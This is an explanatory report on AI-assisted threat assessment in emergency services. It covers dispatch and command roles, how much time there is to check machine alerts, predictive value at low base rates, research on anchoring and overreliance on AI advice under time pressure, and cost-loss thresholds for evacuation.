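# AI-Assisted Threat Assessment in Emergency Management: Decision Procedures, Conflicting Assessments and Review

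## Emergency decisions and the place of AI in them

Emergency management is the work of preparing for, responding to and recovering from fires, floods, earthquakes, attacks and other events that threaten people or property. Ambulance, fire and police services, utilities, hospitals and local governments each do part of this work, and a fairly small profession of emergency managers coordinates them. Much of the response depends on threat assessment, which means judging quickly and from limited information whether a danger is real, how severe it is, where it is and how soon it will do harm. People have always made these assessments from phone calls, instruments and what crews see on arrival, and increasingly they also have one produced by software.

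The threat assessment matters because protective actions depend on it, such as ordering an evacuation, warning the public, shutting down a facility or dispatching an ambulance. The decision window for such an action runs from the first usable sign of a threat to the last moment at which acting still helps. Its length largely determines how thoroughly a person can check a machine's assessment before relying on it.

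### Who decides

Suppose that at 14:02 on a dry, windy afternoon, a camera on a ridge picks up smoke and software connected to the camera flags it. Two minutes later, a driver phones the emergency number. The call-taker asks where the caller is and what is burning, and types the answers into the computer-aided dispatch system, which the control room uses to log incidents and track vehicles. The dispatcher, who may be the same person in a small centre, chooses which engines to send. Titles and legal powers differ from place to place.

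*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same chain for medical calls in the United States. Crews receive details over the radio and from the dispatch system through terminals in their vehicles. They form a picture of the scene before they arrive, so a wrong guess at this first step can mislead them about what they will find.

At 14:10 the dispatcher alerts the duty officer, the person on call for the fire service or the local emergency management office, who decides whether an incident needs more than the routine response. Duty officers seldom see the incident and work by phone and laptop, often from home. The first fire officer to reach the scene, at 14:21, becomes the incident commander and directs the crews there until someone more senior takes over. At 14:35 the commander reports that the fire is running towards a town of 6,000 people. The duty officer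 then opens the emergency operations centre, where staff from police, fire, transport, utilities and public information share information and find resources for the crews. The evacuation order comes from whoever has the power to issue it locally, perhaps a sheriff or an elected official, usually on the commander's advice.

The people who make emergency decisions have different information and different needs. When a fire is reported, the call-taker needs to know whether the report is real and where the fire is. The commander already knows the fire is real and wants to know where it will be in an hour. An AI product that serves one well can be useless to the other.

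### How much time there is to check

Earthquake warnings leave the least time for decisions. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves ahead of the slower ones that do most of the damage. Instruments near the source detect the first waves, and software estimates the earthquake's size and position and sends a warning to phones, trains and factories further away. People there may get a few seconds or some tens of seconds, and people close to the source may get no warning. Nobody can review an alert in that time. Instead, engineers and officials decide beforehand what signal triggers a warning and what people should do when they receive it, and they review what happened afterwards. This arrangement is tolerable largely because the protective action takes little time or effort. Someone who takes cover under a table unnecessarily loses about a minute. False warnings still reduce trust, however,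 and ShakeAlert, the public system for the US West Coast, has sent out a warning of an earthquake that never happened.

Emergency calls and reports of a weapon leave only minutes to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research on ambulance dispatch, describes an evaluation of software that analyses calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised the arrest after a median of 72 seconds and the dispatchers after 94. A dispatcher who sees the alert at 72 seconds has time to ask the caller one more question about the patient's breathing. With a reported weapon, an operator can look at the camera frame and perhaps ring the front desk. An operator or dispatcher can make one or two such checks, but each takes time that matters if the threat is real.

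Wildfires and floods usually leave tens of minutes to hours for a decision. In that time, a duty officer can compare two forecasts, send up a drone, phone a meteorologist or wait for the first crew's report. The time needed to carry out the decision shortens this window. If a forecast shows a fire reaching a town at 18:00 and clearing the town takes two hours, the officer must decide by 16:00. If the forecast is only ready at 14:40, the officer has eighty minutes to decide, including any time spent on consultation.

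The classes apply to individual decisions, not to whole incidents. The town has eighty minutes, but a household next to the fire has five, so the commander may have to send a crew to that house based on the first report while the operations centre is still discussing the rest of the town.

### What the software produces, and what it may do

Hou and colleagues sort the AI used in ambulance work by technique into language models, predictive models, image analysis and speech processing. The form of the output matters more to the person making the decision. A detector alert indicates only that something is present, such as smoke, a gun or a probable cardiac arrest. A risk score is a number attached to a case, which lets a dispatcher rank patients. A forecast describes how the hazard will develop, so it is the only one of these outputs that directly indicates how soon harm will come. The newest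 kind of output is text from a language model, which may summarise reports or also recommend an action.

These outputs fail in different ways. A detector alert is easy to check against the image or call that triggered it, but a forecast can't yet be checked against what happens. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review for the European Commission by a consortium of European academies, warns that models can be overconfident when conditions drift away from their training data. This drift is common in crises because crises are rare. Language models can produce fluent but false statements, and someone who reads only a summary can't see what it leaves out.

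The definitions of AI used by Hou and colleagues and by SAPEA exclude software that follows fixed rules without learning from data. Much earthquake warning software applies established seismology, so it hardly counts as AI under these definitions. This report still covers it because the people who rely on it, like those who rely on AI, must decide in advance what actions a machine's alert should trigger.

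Most arrangements give the software one of four degrees of authority. At the lowest, it only informs, for example by showing a smoke alert on the dispatcher's screen. At the second, it recommends an action, such as evacuating two zones. At the third, it acts unless the dispatcher vetoes the action, so an engine leaves after thirty seconds unless the dispatcher cancels it. At the highest, it acts alone.

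SAPEA uses a coarser and more common scheme. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. This category covers informing and recommending. With a human on the loop, the system acts within set limits while a person supervises and can intervene, which is close to acting unless vetoed. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without routine oversight. SAPEA adds that approval counts as control only if the person can understand and question the advice, so a dispatcher who approves recommendations too complicated to assess does not control the system's actions.

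Which degree suits which emergency decision is an open question. Researchers have studied it for weapons, automated vehicles and medicine, but SAPEA found no evidence yet on adequate levels of control for different uses in crisis management. The time classes still set some limits. A system that waits for approval is useless when a decision is needed within seconds, and there is seldom a good reason to let software order an evacuation by itself when hours are available.

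Products now on sale mostly stay at the lower degrees of authority. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the US market from the research organisation RAND, finds that AI in warning and evacuation products is used mainly to detect triggers, model hazards, draft messages and plan routes. Mostly, people or fixed rules still deliver alerts, issue orders and move the public. But the degree of authority depends on the whole chain. If a learned detector feeds a fixed rule that sends the alert, the two together act without a person, even though the AI part only informs. Some of the products RAND lists connect gun detection to notification devices inside a building, and whether a person comes between the two depends on how the buyer sets them up.

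The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities among those services. Providers of these systems must build in human oversight, which SAPEA interprets as ruling out fully autonomous decisions even when time is short. General early-warning tools are not classified as high-risk unless they directly affect dispatch. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

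### Accuracy when real threats are rare

Vendors tend to describe a detector by one or two percentages, and these are easy to misread. Sensitivity is the share of real threats that an assessor flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Neither tells a dispatcher what she most wants to know when an alert appears, which is how likely it is to be real. That figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all the cases screened in which the threat is real:

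positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a hypothetical weapon detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 10,000 camera clips, one of which shows a real weapon. It will probably flag that clip, but it will also flag 1% of the 9,999 harmless ones, producing about 100 false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99), or a little under 1%. Even if an operator has learned that the detector is "99% accurate", about 99 in 100 alerts will be for harmless objects such as umbrellas or phones.

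That can still be a useful detector, because it has cut 10,000 clips to about 100, which a person can look through. Whether anyone has time to do so depends on the volume of footage. If each clip lasts ten seconds, 10,000 clips are a little over a day of footage from one camera, and a false alarm comes up roughly every seventeen minutes. If one desk monitors fifty such cameras, a false alarm comes up every twenty seconds. That leaves almost no time for the human check that seemed manageable in a trial with one camera, even though the detector is no worse.

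The base rate also changes with circumstances. Suppose the operator runs the detector only on clips from a building where someone has already reported a gun, and one clip in a hundred shows it. Out of 10,000 clips, the same detector would flag 95 of the 100 that show the gun and 99 of the 9,900 that don't, so nearly half its alerts would be real. An alert that would otherwise deserve only a quick look may then justify a lockdown.

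The same arithmetic applies to a real case in dispatch research. Lee and colleagues report an analysis of a cardiac arrest detector in live use, with a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 97.1% and a positive predictive value of 17.1%. Those figures imply a base rate of about seven arrests per thousand calls. In a thousand calls, the software flags six of the seven arrests, misses one and raises about 29 false alarms. The arrest it misses becomes a missed event if the dispatcher also fails to catch it. Misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers were common among the misses. These also mislead human listeners, so dispatchers cannot be relied on to catch every arrest the software misses.

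### How far adoption has gone

Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI products for emergency management from 717 companies, all headquartered in the United States. They divided emergency management into 45 areas of work and searched for products in each between October 2025 and March 2026, using web searches, company databases, conference exhibitor lists and expert suggestions. This gave them 1,892 candidates, which they narrowed to the final 1,179. Language models gathered most of the product details from public sources. A model from a second provider checked the details, and analysts reviewed a random sample of 240 products by hand.

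Response accounts for 53% of the products, recovery for 36% and preparedness for 12%. More than three quarters of the response products support situational awareness (collecting information about hazards and conditions) or incident coordination. The products are therefore concentrated on the kind of work done by the people in the invented fire. About half the products were built for emergency management or have a documented use in it, while more than 40% are general tools that might be adapted.

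This count covers what companies offer. Jensen and colleagues did not observe which products particular agencies use or how well the products perform, and their search favoured companies with a strong online presence. Independent assurance is also scarce. Under 1% of the products carry even a company's claim to follow either of the two main standards for governing AI.

The RAND team relied on a 2025 study from Argonne National Laboratory for data on AI use inside emergency management offices. AI was the least accessible of the eight technologies surveyed at every level of government. Local offices serving more than 500,000 residents were over twice as likely to have access to it as those serving fewer than 50,000, and only 3% of state offices provided AI resources to local or tribal ones. The data are more than a year old and the field is moving fast, so the figures are probably higher now.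 Large offices' lead in access seems more likely to last, since small offices often have one full-time employee or none.

One would expect the best evidence to come from ambulance dispatch, which has large numbers of recorded calls and a medical tradition of trials. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for work published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies that met their criteria. Eleven of these built a model from past records and tested it only on data from the same source, without external validation on independent data such as calls from another service. None of the eleven checked calibration, which is whether about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk turn out to be real. An agency that wants to act whenever the risk passes an agreed figure needs that check. The reviewers rated all eleven studies at high risk of bias.

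The results were mixed even on tasks that suited the models. One model was 75.0% accurate, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers. Another was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) and overrated the urgency of fewer cases, but it underrated the urgency of slightly more (8.1% against 6.7%). Whether the second model is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to underrate a dying patient's urgency than to send an ambulance needlessly, and accuracy does not measure that difference.

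Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials. One, in Copenhagen, found no significant gain in dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest. The other tested a machine-learning risk score for ranking patients when ambulances were short, and the share of correct rankings rose from 62.5% to 68.3% with the score. The gain was modest, its confidence interval barely excluded zero effect, and the reviewers judged the trial to be at high risk of bias.

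The evidence for language models is thinner still. Two studies used a language model as the main model, both with simulated calls or written scenarios. In one, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are probably a poor guide to their performance. The figures also measure agreement with experts, and there were no real patients whose outcomes could show who was right. Lee and colleagues may have missed newer work because they excluded preprints and conference papers, where much computer science research first appears.

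## How time pressure changes the use of AI advice

The accuracy figures so far mostly describe software working alone. Whether an accurate alert helps also depends on what the dispatcher or commander does with it, and people use advice differently when they are short of time.

### How experienced commanders decide

Command doctrine usually sets out a cycle in which the commander collects and analyses information, draws up several courses of action, compares them and picks the best. Real incidents rarely leave time for this. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues explain in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (2026) that experienced commanders work more as the psychologist Gary Klein described in his recognition-primed decision model.

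The commander who reaches the invented wildfire at 14:21 looks at the smoke, the slope and the wind, and recognises a kind of fire she has fought before. This brings to mind a usual response, such as attacking one flank from the road. She imagines her crews carrying out the attack and where the wind will have pushed the fire in ten minutes. If she thinks the plan will work, she orders it. If she sees a problem, such as the only way out crossing the fire's path, she adjusts the plan, or drops it and imagines the next one that occurs to her. This is fast because she considers one option at a time and stops at the first she expects to work.

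It also depends on recognising the situation correctly. In 2013, firefighters at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, met what looked like a building fire. Their routines strongly favoured going in to put it out. The ammonium nitrate stored there detonated and killed several of them. Kern and colleagues point out that the decision fitted the cues the crews had. Imagining the plan first would not have helped much, because the crews would have imagined fighting an ordinary building fire, without an explosion.

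CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes in an undated guide that pattern matching requires experience of many similar incidents, and that major incidents are too rare to provide it. A commander who recognises nothing familiar may delay the decision to wait for more information, which sometimes never comes. Exercises and simulations can provide some of the missing experience.

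An AI assessment could help by giving the commander a cue she lacks, such as a record of explosives on the site, before she settles on a plan. It could also do harm by suggesting the wrong kind of incident, because she would then mentally test her plan against a situation that doesn't exist. The outcome depends partly on how much weight she gives the assessment, which changes with the time she has.

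### Why the first assessment weighs more

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. The usual explanation, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start from this anchor and adjust. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Someone in a hurry stops sooner and ends up closer to the anchor.

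Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, expressed this as a distorted version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Applied to a threat, it reads:

odds that the threat is real = (prior odds)^γ × (strength of own evidence)^α × (strength of AI's output)^β

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is to appear if the threat is real than if it isn't. If a person weighs everything correctly, all three exponents equal 1. A β above 1 means she anchors on the AI, and a γ above 1 means she gives too much weight to what she believed beforehand, which is confirmation bias.

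Suppose a dispatcher gets a smoke alert on a dusty day, when one such alert in five would normally be a fire, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The software gives a confidence level that is six times as likely if there is a fire as if there isn't. The picture looks like dust to her, and such a picture is three times as likely if there is no fire. If she weighs the evidence correctly, the odds are ¼ × 6 × ⅓, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. If she anchors on the software with β = 2, the 6 becomes 36, the odds become 3 to 1, and a fire feels 75% likely to her. She would then probably send an engine, though the evidence hasn't changed. The formula assumes that her evidence and the software's are independent. If both rest on the same hazy image, she counts part of it twice even when β = 1.

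To test whether more time reduces anchoring on a model's prediction, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used ten facts about each student to predict whether the student would pass a class, and they saw a simple model's prediction from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

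The researchers had encouraged trust by saying that the model was 85% accurate, when only 58% of the predictions shown were right. They also had no comparison group working without the model, so some of the improvement may come from having longer to read the facts. Whatever the cause, the practical result for a control room is that people with less time miss more of the AI's errors.

When time is limited, people might give more of it to the predictions the AI is least sure about. In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues allowed 25 seconds for predictions in which the model had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. Participants who also saw the model's confidence got better at rejecting its wrong, low-confidence predictions, but overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. An agency that used this approach would need a model whose confidence matches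 its accuracy, and none of the eleven dispatch models in Lee and colleagues' review had passed a calibration check.

### Advice before or after an initial assessment

Rastogi's participants always saw the AI's advice first. The alternative is to ask people for an initial assessment, their own judgement formed before they see the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders with and without time pressure.

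Swaroop and colleagues also recruited their participants online, and asked them to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, from which the participant worked out the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, always with a short reason. A timer allowed 60 seconds per alien, then turned red and kept counting, which put participants under time pressure but still let them finish. They scored a full point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one. The researchers measured overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants adopted.

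In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. When advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were unclear partly because people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, with or without the clock.

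| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Accuracy, no clock | Seconds per case, no clock | Overreliance, no clock | Accuracy, clock | Seconds per case, clock | Overreliance, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after an initial assessment | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

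Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before judging a case were 14 seconds faster per case than people who judged first, and they adopted 59% of its poor recommendations, compared with 44%. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, and the two-point difference could be due to chance. Without time pressure, it hardly mattered whether people saw the advice before or after making their own judgment.

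People accepted many more bad recommendations but lost little by doing so. The AI's advice was poor in only 40% of cases, so an extra 15 percentage points of overreliance affects about six cases in a hundred, and half of the poor recommendations still earned half a point. People also gained by quickly following the advice in the other 60%. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 22 for someone who judges first. Showing the advice first is clearly better when cases are queuing and mistakes do little harm.

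Emergency alerts can be correct much less often than this. Only about 17% of the alerts from the live cardiac arrest detector described earlier were real, so a dispatcher who accepted them out of habit would be wrong about five times in six. That error rate is tolerable if accepting an alert means asking the caller one more question, but it is a bigger problem if it means diverting the nearest ambulance from another patient.

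Swaroop and colleagues also split the participants into two halves by how much they overrelied on the AI. Under time pressure, the half who overrelied less did better with the AI's help than either people without AI or the AI alone. The other half did better than people without AI but no better than the AI alone. This comparison is partly circular, because people who accept fewer wrong answers tend to score higher. However, when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes, they found largely the same pattern in the second ten, which suggests that overreliance is a fairly stable habit.

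Which order worked best depended on whether people tended to overrely on the AI's advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who overrelied scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they judged first. The others did well with the advice first and were quicker. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, so it needs further testing before a control room relies on it. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would overrely, so a supervisor would have to find out by watching how people handle wrong advice in exercises.

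When people assess a case before seeing the AI's advice, time pressure can make them rely on that advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had for their initial assessment from the time they had to reconsider it. Shortening the initial phase had no consistent effect on reliance, since the effect depended on the task. With less time to reconsider, participants usually followed the AI less and generally kept their first answers.

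Taken with Rastogi's results, this suggests that hurried people stay close to whichever assessment came first, the machine's or their own. Swaroop's second experiment doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because overreliance among people who judged first rose slightly under time pressure, from 36% to 44%. However, the time pressure in that experiment applied to both steps.

### Do trained responders behave in the same way?

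The AI used in these experiments is now out of date, and people who use AI every day may treat its advice differently. The puzzles, which involved treating sick aliens, are also unlike emergency work. Participants had all the information on screen, could easily check the AI's reason, and had no experience that would help them recognise a case. A commander has incomplete information but can compare the situation with many earlier fires.

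A recent medical experiment addresses part of the gap. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. They did this first without AI, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

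The professionals relied on the AI more under time pressure, as the lay participants had. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown, and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57. With the countdown, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Reliance, measured on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), was about 0.06 lower with each higher band of experience. There were four bands, and only two participants were in the lowest.

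Relying on the AI was often sensible. The professionals' average error was lower with it, at 11.7 percentage points instead of 13.6 without the countdown, and 12.2 instead of 15.3 with the countdown. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample is above 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the professional followed the AI across that threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38. Advice can therefore improve estimates on average and still make decisions worse at a cut-off, which is where an emergency service would have to act.

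The countdown didn't make these right-to-wrong switches more frequent, as there were 19 with it and 19 without. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but that comparison rests on very few cases. No one repeated the task without the AI, so some of the switches may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of a person estimating the same image twice.

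Pathologists do different work from incident commanders, and a countdown in a browser creates only mild pressure, so these findings may not carry over to emergencies. A trauma-care experiment on displays, covered in the section on alerts, comes closer to emergency work. Most evidence from responders themselves concerns stress in general. *Emergency management decision-making in a changing world* (Butler, Flin and colleagues, 2024) reviews simulated incidents in which stress distorted the information that fire commanders accepted. Stress probably affects their use of AI advice too, but the simulations can't show whether they would accept too much of it or too little.

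The direction of the effect probably carries over to trained responders, at least for advice that arrives first, but the sizes probably don't. The 14 seconds that an initial assessment added in the puzzles is an especially poor guide. A commander who recognises a familiar kind of fire may form her assessment almost at once, but in an unfamiliar incident her assessment will take longer and be less useful. Swaroop and colleagues report that *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment that compared the same two orders for reading X-rays, found no difference in time between them.

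### What an initial assessment costs

The best reason to ask people for an initial assessment is that it protects them from the AI's errors, but it also makes them more likely to dismiss the AI when it is right. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked lay participants whether two photographs showed the same person. In one of three experiments, some participants decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed it less often than people who saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy was no better. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases, so being more suspicious of it in general was bound to lead to some mistakes. Kokje and colleagues didn't test time pressure, but judging by Cao's results, having little time to reconsider would make this worse.

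An initial assessment can also entrench the person's own mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, found that pathology experts relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own wrong one. Time pressure seemed to weaken this effect. The study had the same design and number of participants as *Stuck on Suggestions* and appears to involve the same people, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI agreed with a wrong decision, almost none of them changed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

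Agreement between the dispatcher and the AI is weak evidence that they are right if both relied on the same wrong information, such as a caller's mistaken claim that the patient is breathing normally. Asking the dispatcher to judge before seeing the AI's assessment does not prevent this kind of shared error.

In the cardiac arrest evaluation described earlier, the software was typically about 22 seconds faster than the dispatchers. If the system hides its alert until the dispatcher has made up her mind, she loses most of that lead. A prompt for a quick provisional judgement could recover some of it, but if the prompt appeared only when the software detected something, it would reveal the alert. It would have to appear at a fixed point in every call, perhaps after a minute, and accept a single keypress. This proposal is untested, and it would add a small task to a great many calls unrelated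 to cardiac arrest.

Whether people should form their own assessment before seeing the AI's advice therefore depends largely on how much time they have. With seconds, as in an earthquake warning, nobody can form an initial assessment. With a minute or two, showing the advice first makes sense if the response takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as asking the caller another question. Before a lockdown, it is probably worth spending a few seconds looking at the camera frame without the software's label. With hours, the time needed for an initial assessment is almost negligible. The duty officer who has eighty minutes to decide about the town can spend two of them writing down where she expects the fire to go before she opens the AI's forecast.

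She may then find her own forecast hard to give up. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on time-critical decisions and lists stronger commitment to initial choices among the effects of stress. Writing down her reasons as well, such as a westerly wind and a wide road in the fire's path, might help because she can check each one against the AI's forecast and new reports. This proposal also still needs a trial.

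## Thresholds and actions agreed in advance

The duty officer now has two forecasts of how likely the fire is to reach the town, her own and the software's. She can't tell from either one how likely it has to be before 6,000 people should leave. If she recommends evacuation at 10%, most such fires will miss the town and people will have left home for nothing, but if she waits for 50%, she will sometimes be too late.

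An action threshold is the probability above which a service takes a protective action. The right threshold depends on how much disruption the action would cause and how much loss it would prevent, and a service can estimate both before an incident. During one, there is rarely time, and the two are hard to compare fairly because the disruption, such as closed businesses and jammed roads, is certain and immediate, while the loss from not acting is only possible. An officer whose last evacuation proved unnecessary may also want more evidence this time, even though the earlier incident has no bearing on this one. Weighing lives against disruption is also a political judgement, which elected officials have more right to make than the officer on call. Writing the threshold down beforehand also gives reviewers a definite figure to examine later, and they can assess whether it was badly chosen.

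### What acting costs and what it saves

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule for such choices, the cost-loss model. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. C is the cost of acting, which the service pays whether or not the threat is real. L is the loss that acting avoids if it is. Acting costs C. Not acting costs L with probability p, which is pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or:

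act when p > C/L

Suppose evacuating the town costs $2 million and avoids a loss of $40 million if the fire arrives, including a dollar value for deaths and injuries. The threshold probability for evacuating is then 2/40, or 5%. If the service evacuated twenty times at exactly that probability, about nineteen evacuations would be unnecessary. The twenty would cost $40 million in total, equal to the loss avoided in the one real fire.

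L includes only the loss that acting prevents, so it excludes houses that will burn whether or not their owners leave. If the fire is so close that half the residents could no longer get out safely, L is smaller and the threshold for evacuating is higher. At some point, sheltering in place becomes the better action.

C is easy to underestimate. When Washington State mistakenly sounded its coastal tsunami sirens after an earthquake off Alaska, a resident of one town heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions as people drove for high ground, and he worried that people would ignore the next siren (Goldstein-Street, *WA Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*). C also includes lost trust, but how much trust a false alarm destroys is uncertain. *From fire to fault* (Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues, 2025) studied public reactions to alerts during the 2025 Los Angeles fires,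 when one alert went to the whole county by mistake. The mistaken alert had little effect on trust in the alert system. The unhappiest people were those who had to evacuate and received a late alert or none. These results come from a conference poster about one disaster, but they suggest that an agency shouldn't assume a single false alarm greatly damages trust.

Nobody can put exact figures on C and L, but rough ones are often enough. If planners can agree only that L lies between 20 and 80, the threshold lies between 2.5% and 10%. A forecast of 30% is above that range and a forecast of 1% is below it, so planners need to argue further only about forecasts within it.

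### When a better report is on its way

The rule compares acting now with never acting. Often the duty officer can also wait for more information, for example from a drone that will be over the fire in half an hour. Assume for the moment that the drone's report will be perfectly reliable. Waiting then avoids an unnecessary evacuation, but if the fire is coming, the delay adds a loss D, because people leave through thicker smoke on busier roads.

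If she waits and the threat is real, the total cost is C + D. If it isn't, she pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs p(C + D) on average, and acting at once is better when C is less than that:

act now when p > C/(C + D)

With C = 2 and D = 10, the threshold for acting now rather than waiting is 2/12, or about 17%. The average costs of the three choices look like this:

| Probability that the fire reaches the town | Never evacuate | Evacuate now | Wait for the report |
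|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 12 | 2 | 3.6 |

At 10%, she should wait if a report is coming. If the drone can't fly, she should evacuate, because 10% is above the 5% threshold. The threshold for acting now also falls back to 5% at the end of the decision window. If she waits past that point, evacuating no longer helps and she loses everything she could have saved, so C + D equals L.

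Real reports are less reliable, which usually makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the drone's report has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and the officer does what it indicates. In one real fire out of ten, it wrongly gives the all-clear and the town suffers the full loss of 40. In one harmless case out of ten, it causes an unnecessary evacuation. Waiting now costs:

p × [0.9 × (C + D) + 0.1 × L] + (1 − p) × 0.1 × C

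Acting at once is better when C is less than this, that is, when p is above about 12% instead of 17%. If smoke hides so much of the fire that the sensitivity is only 60%, the threshold drops to about 8%.

A report is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. If the fire has a 20% chance of reaching the town and the drone with 60% sensitivity gives the all-clear, the chance is still 10%. The officer would evacuate anyway, so she gains nothing by waiting. She also gains nothing by waiting if the chance is below about 0.8%, because even a warning from the better drone would leave the danger too unlikely to justify evacuating the town.

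These figures apply only if the drone's errors are unrelated to the forecast's. If both depend on the same wrong wind reading, the report adds less than its sensitivity and specificity suggest. The figures also apply only if the report arrives, so a protocol needs a time limit and a default action in case it doesn't.

### A score is not yet a probability

Both rules need a probability, but software often produces a score between 0 and 1 that isn't one. A score of 0.2 from a smoke-detection model may mean that the image looks more like smoke than most images do, not that one in five such images shows a fire. A 5% threshold has no meaning on that scale until someone has checked the model's calibration against past cases.

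An agency with records of past alerts can easily check whether its scores match real probabilities. If 40 of 1,000 past alerts with scores near 0.2 were fires, the true rate is 4%. An officer who read the score as 20% would act when the threshold was 5%, although the real probability was below it. The agency can fix this by replacing each score with the share of real fires among past alerts with similar scores, then testing the new figures on alerts it didn't use to calculate them.

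Rare events make the check harder. Among 200 alerts with a true rate of 5%, chance alone can easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 real fires, so an agency with so few cases can hardly distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 3% or 8%. Forecasts are also hard to check because a correct one will look wrong in the records if crews stop a fire that would have reached the town.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. About 1% of the hypothetical weapon detector's alerts were correct on ordinary footage, but nearly half were correct after someone had reported a gun, so the operator needs a separate table for alerts that follow a report. A new camera, a software update or a different season can also make the figures inaccurate.

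A model can be well calibrated without being useful. In the dispatch study that Lee and colleagues reviewed, about seven in a thousand calls were cardiac arrests. A model that gave every call a 0.7% probability of cardiac arrest would be perfectly calibrated on those calls, but it would not help a dispatcher tell one call from another.

When software gives only a yes-or-no alert, a service can use the alert's positive predictive value, such as the 17% for the cardiac arrest detector, in place of a calibrated probability. If a language model writes that an evacuation is "70% likely" to be necessary, someone also has to check that figure against past cases before a service bases an action on it.

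### From a threshold to a written protocol

Wildfire services often use trigger points instead of probabilities in the field. A trigger point is a ridge, road or river that planners choose in advance, and when the fire crosses it, a crew withdraws or a community leaves. Planners place it by working backwards from the time people need to get out. The invented town needs two hours to clear, so if the fire moves at 3 km an hour, the trigger point should be at least 6 km away. A margin for slow decisions and blocked roads would move it further out.

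The main weakness is that the fire may move faster than assumed. If wind doubles its speed, a line at 6 km gives the town one hour instead of two. A line at 12 km would still give two hours, but it would mean evacuating the town for many fires that never come near it. Planners can draw one line for ordinary days and another for days of extreme wind, and state in the plan which forecast conditions require the second line.

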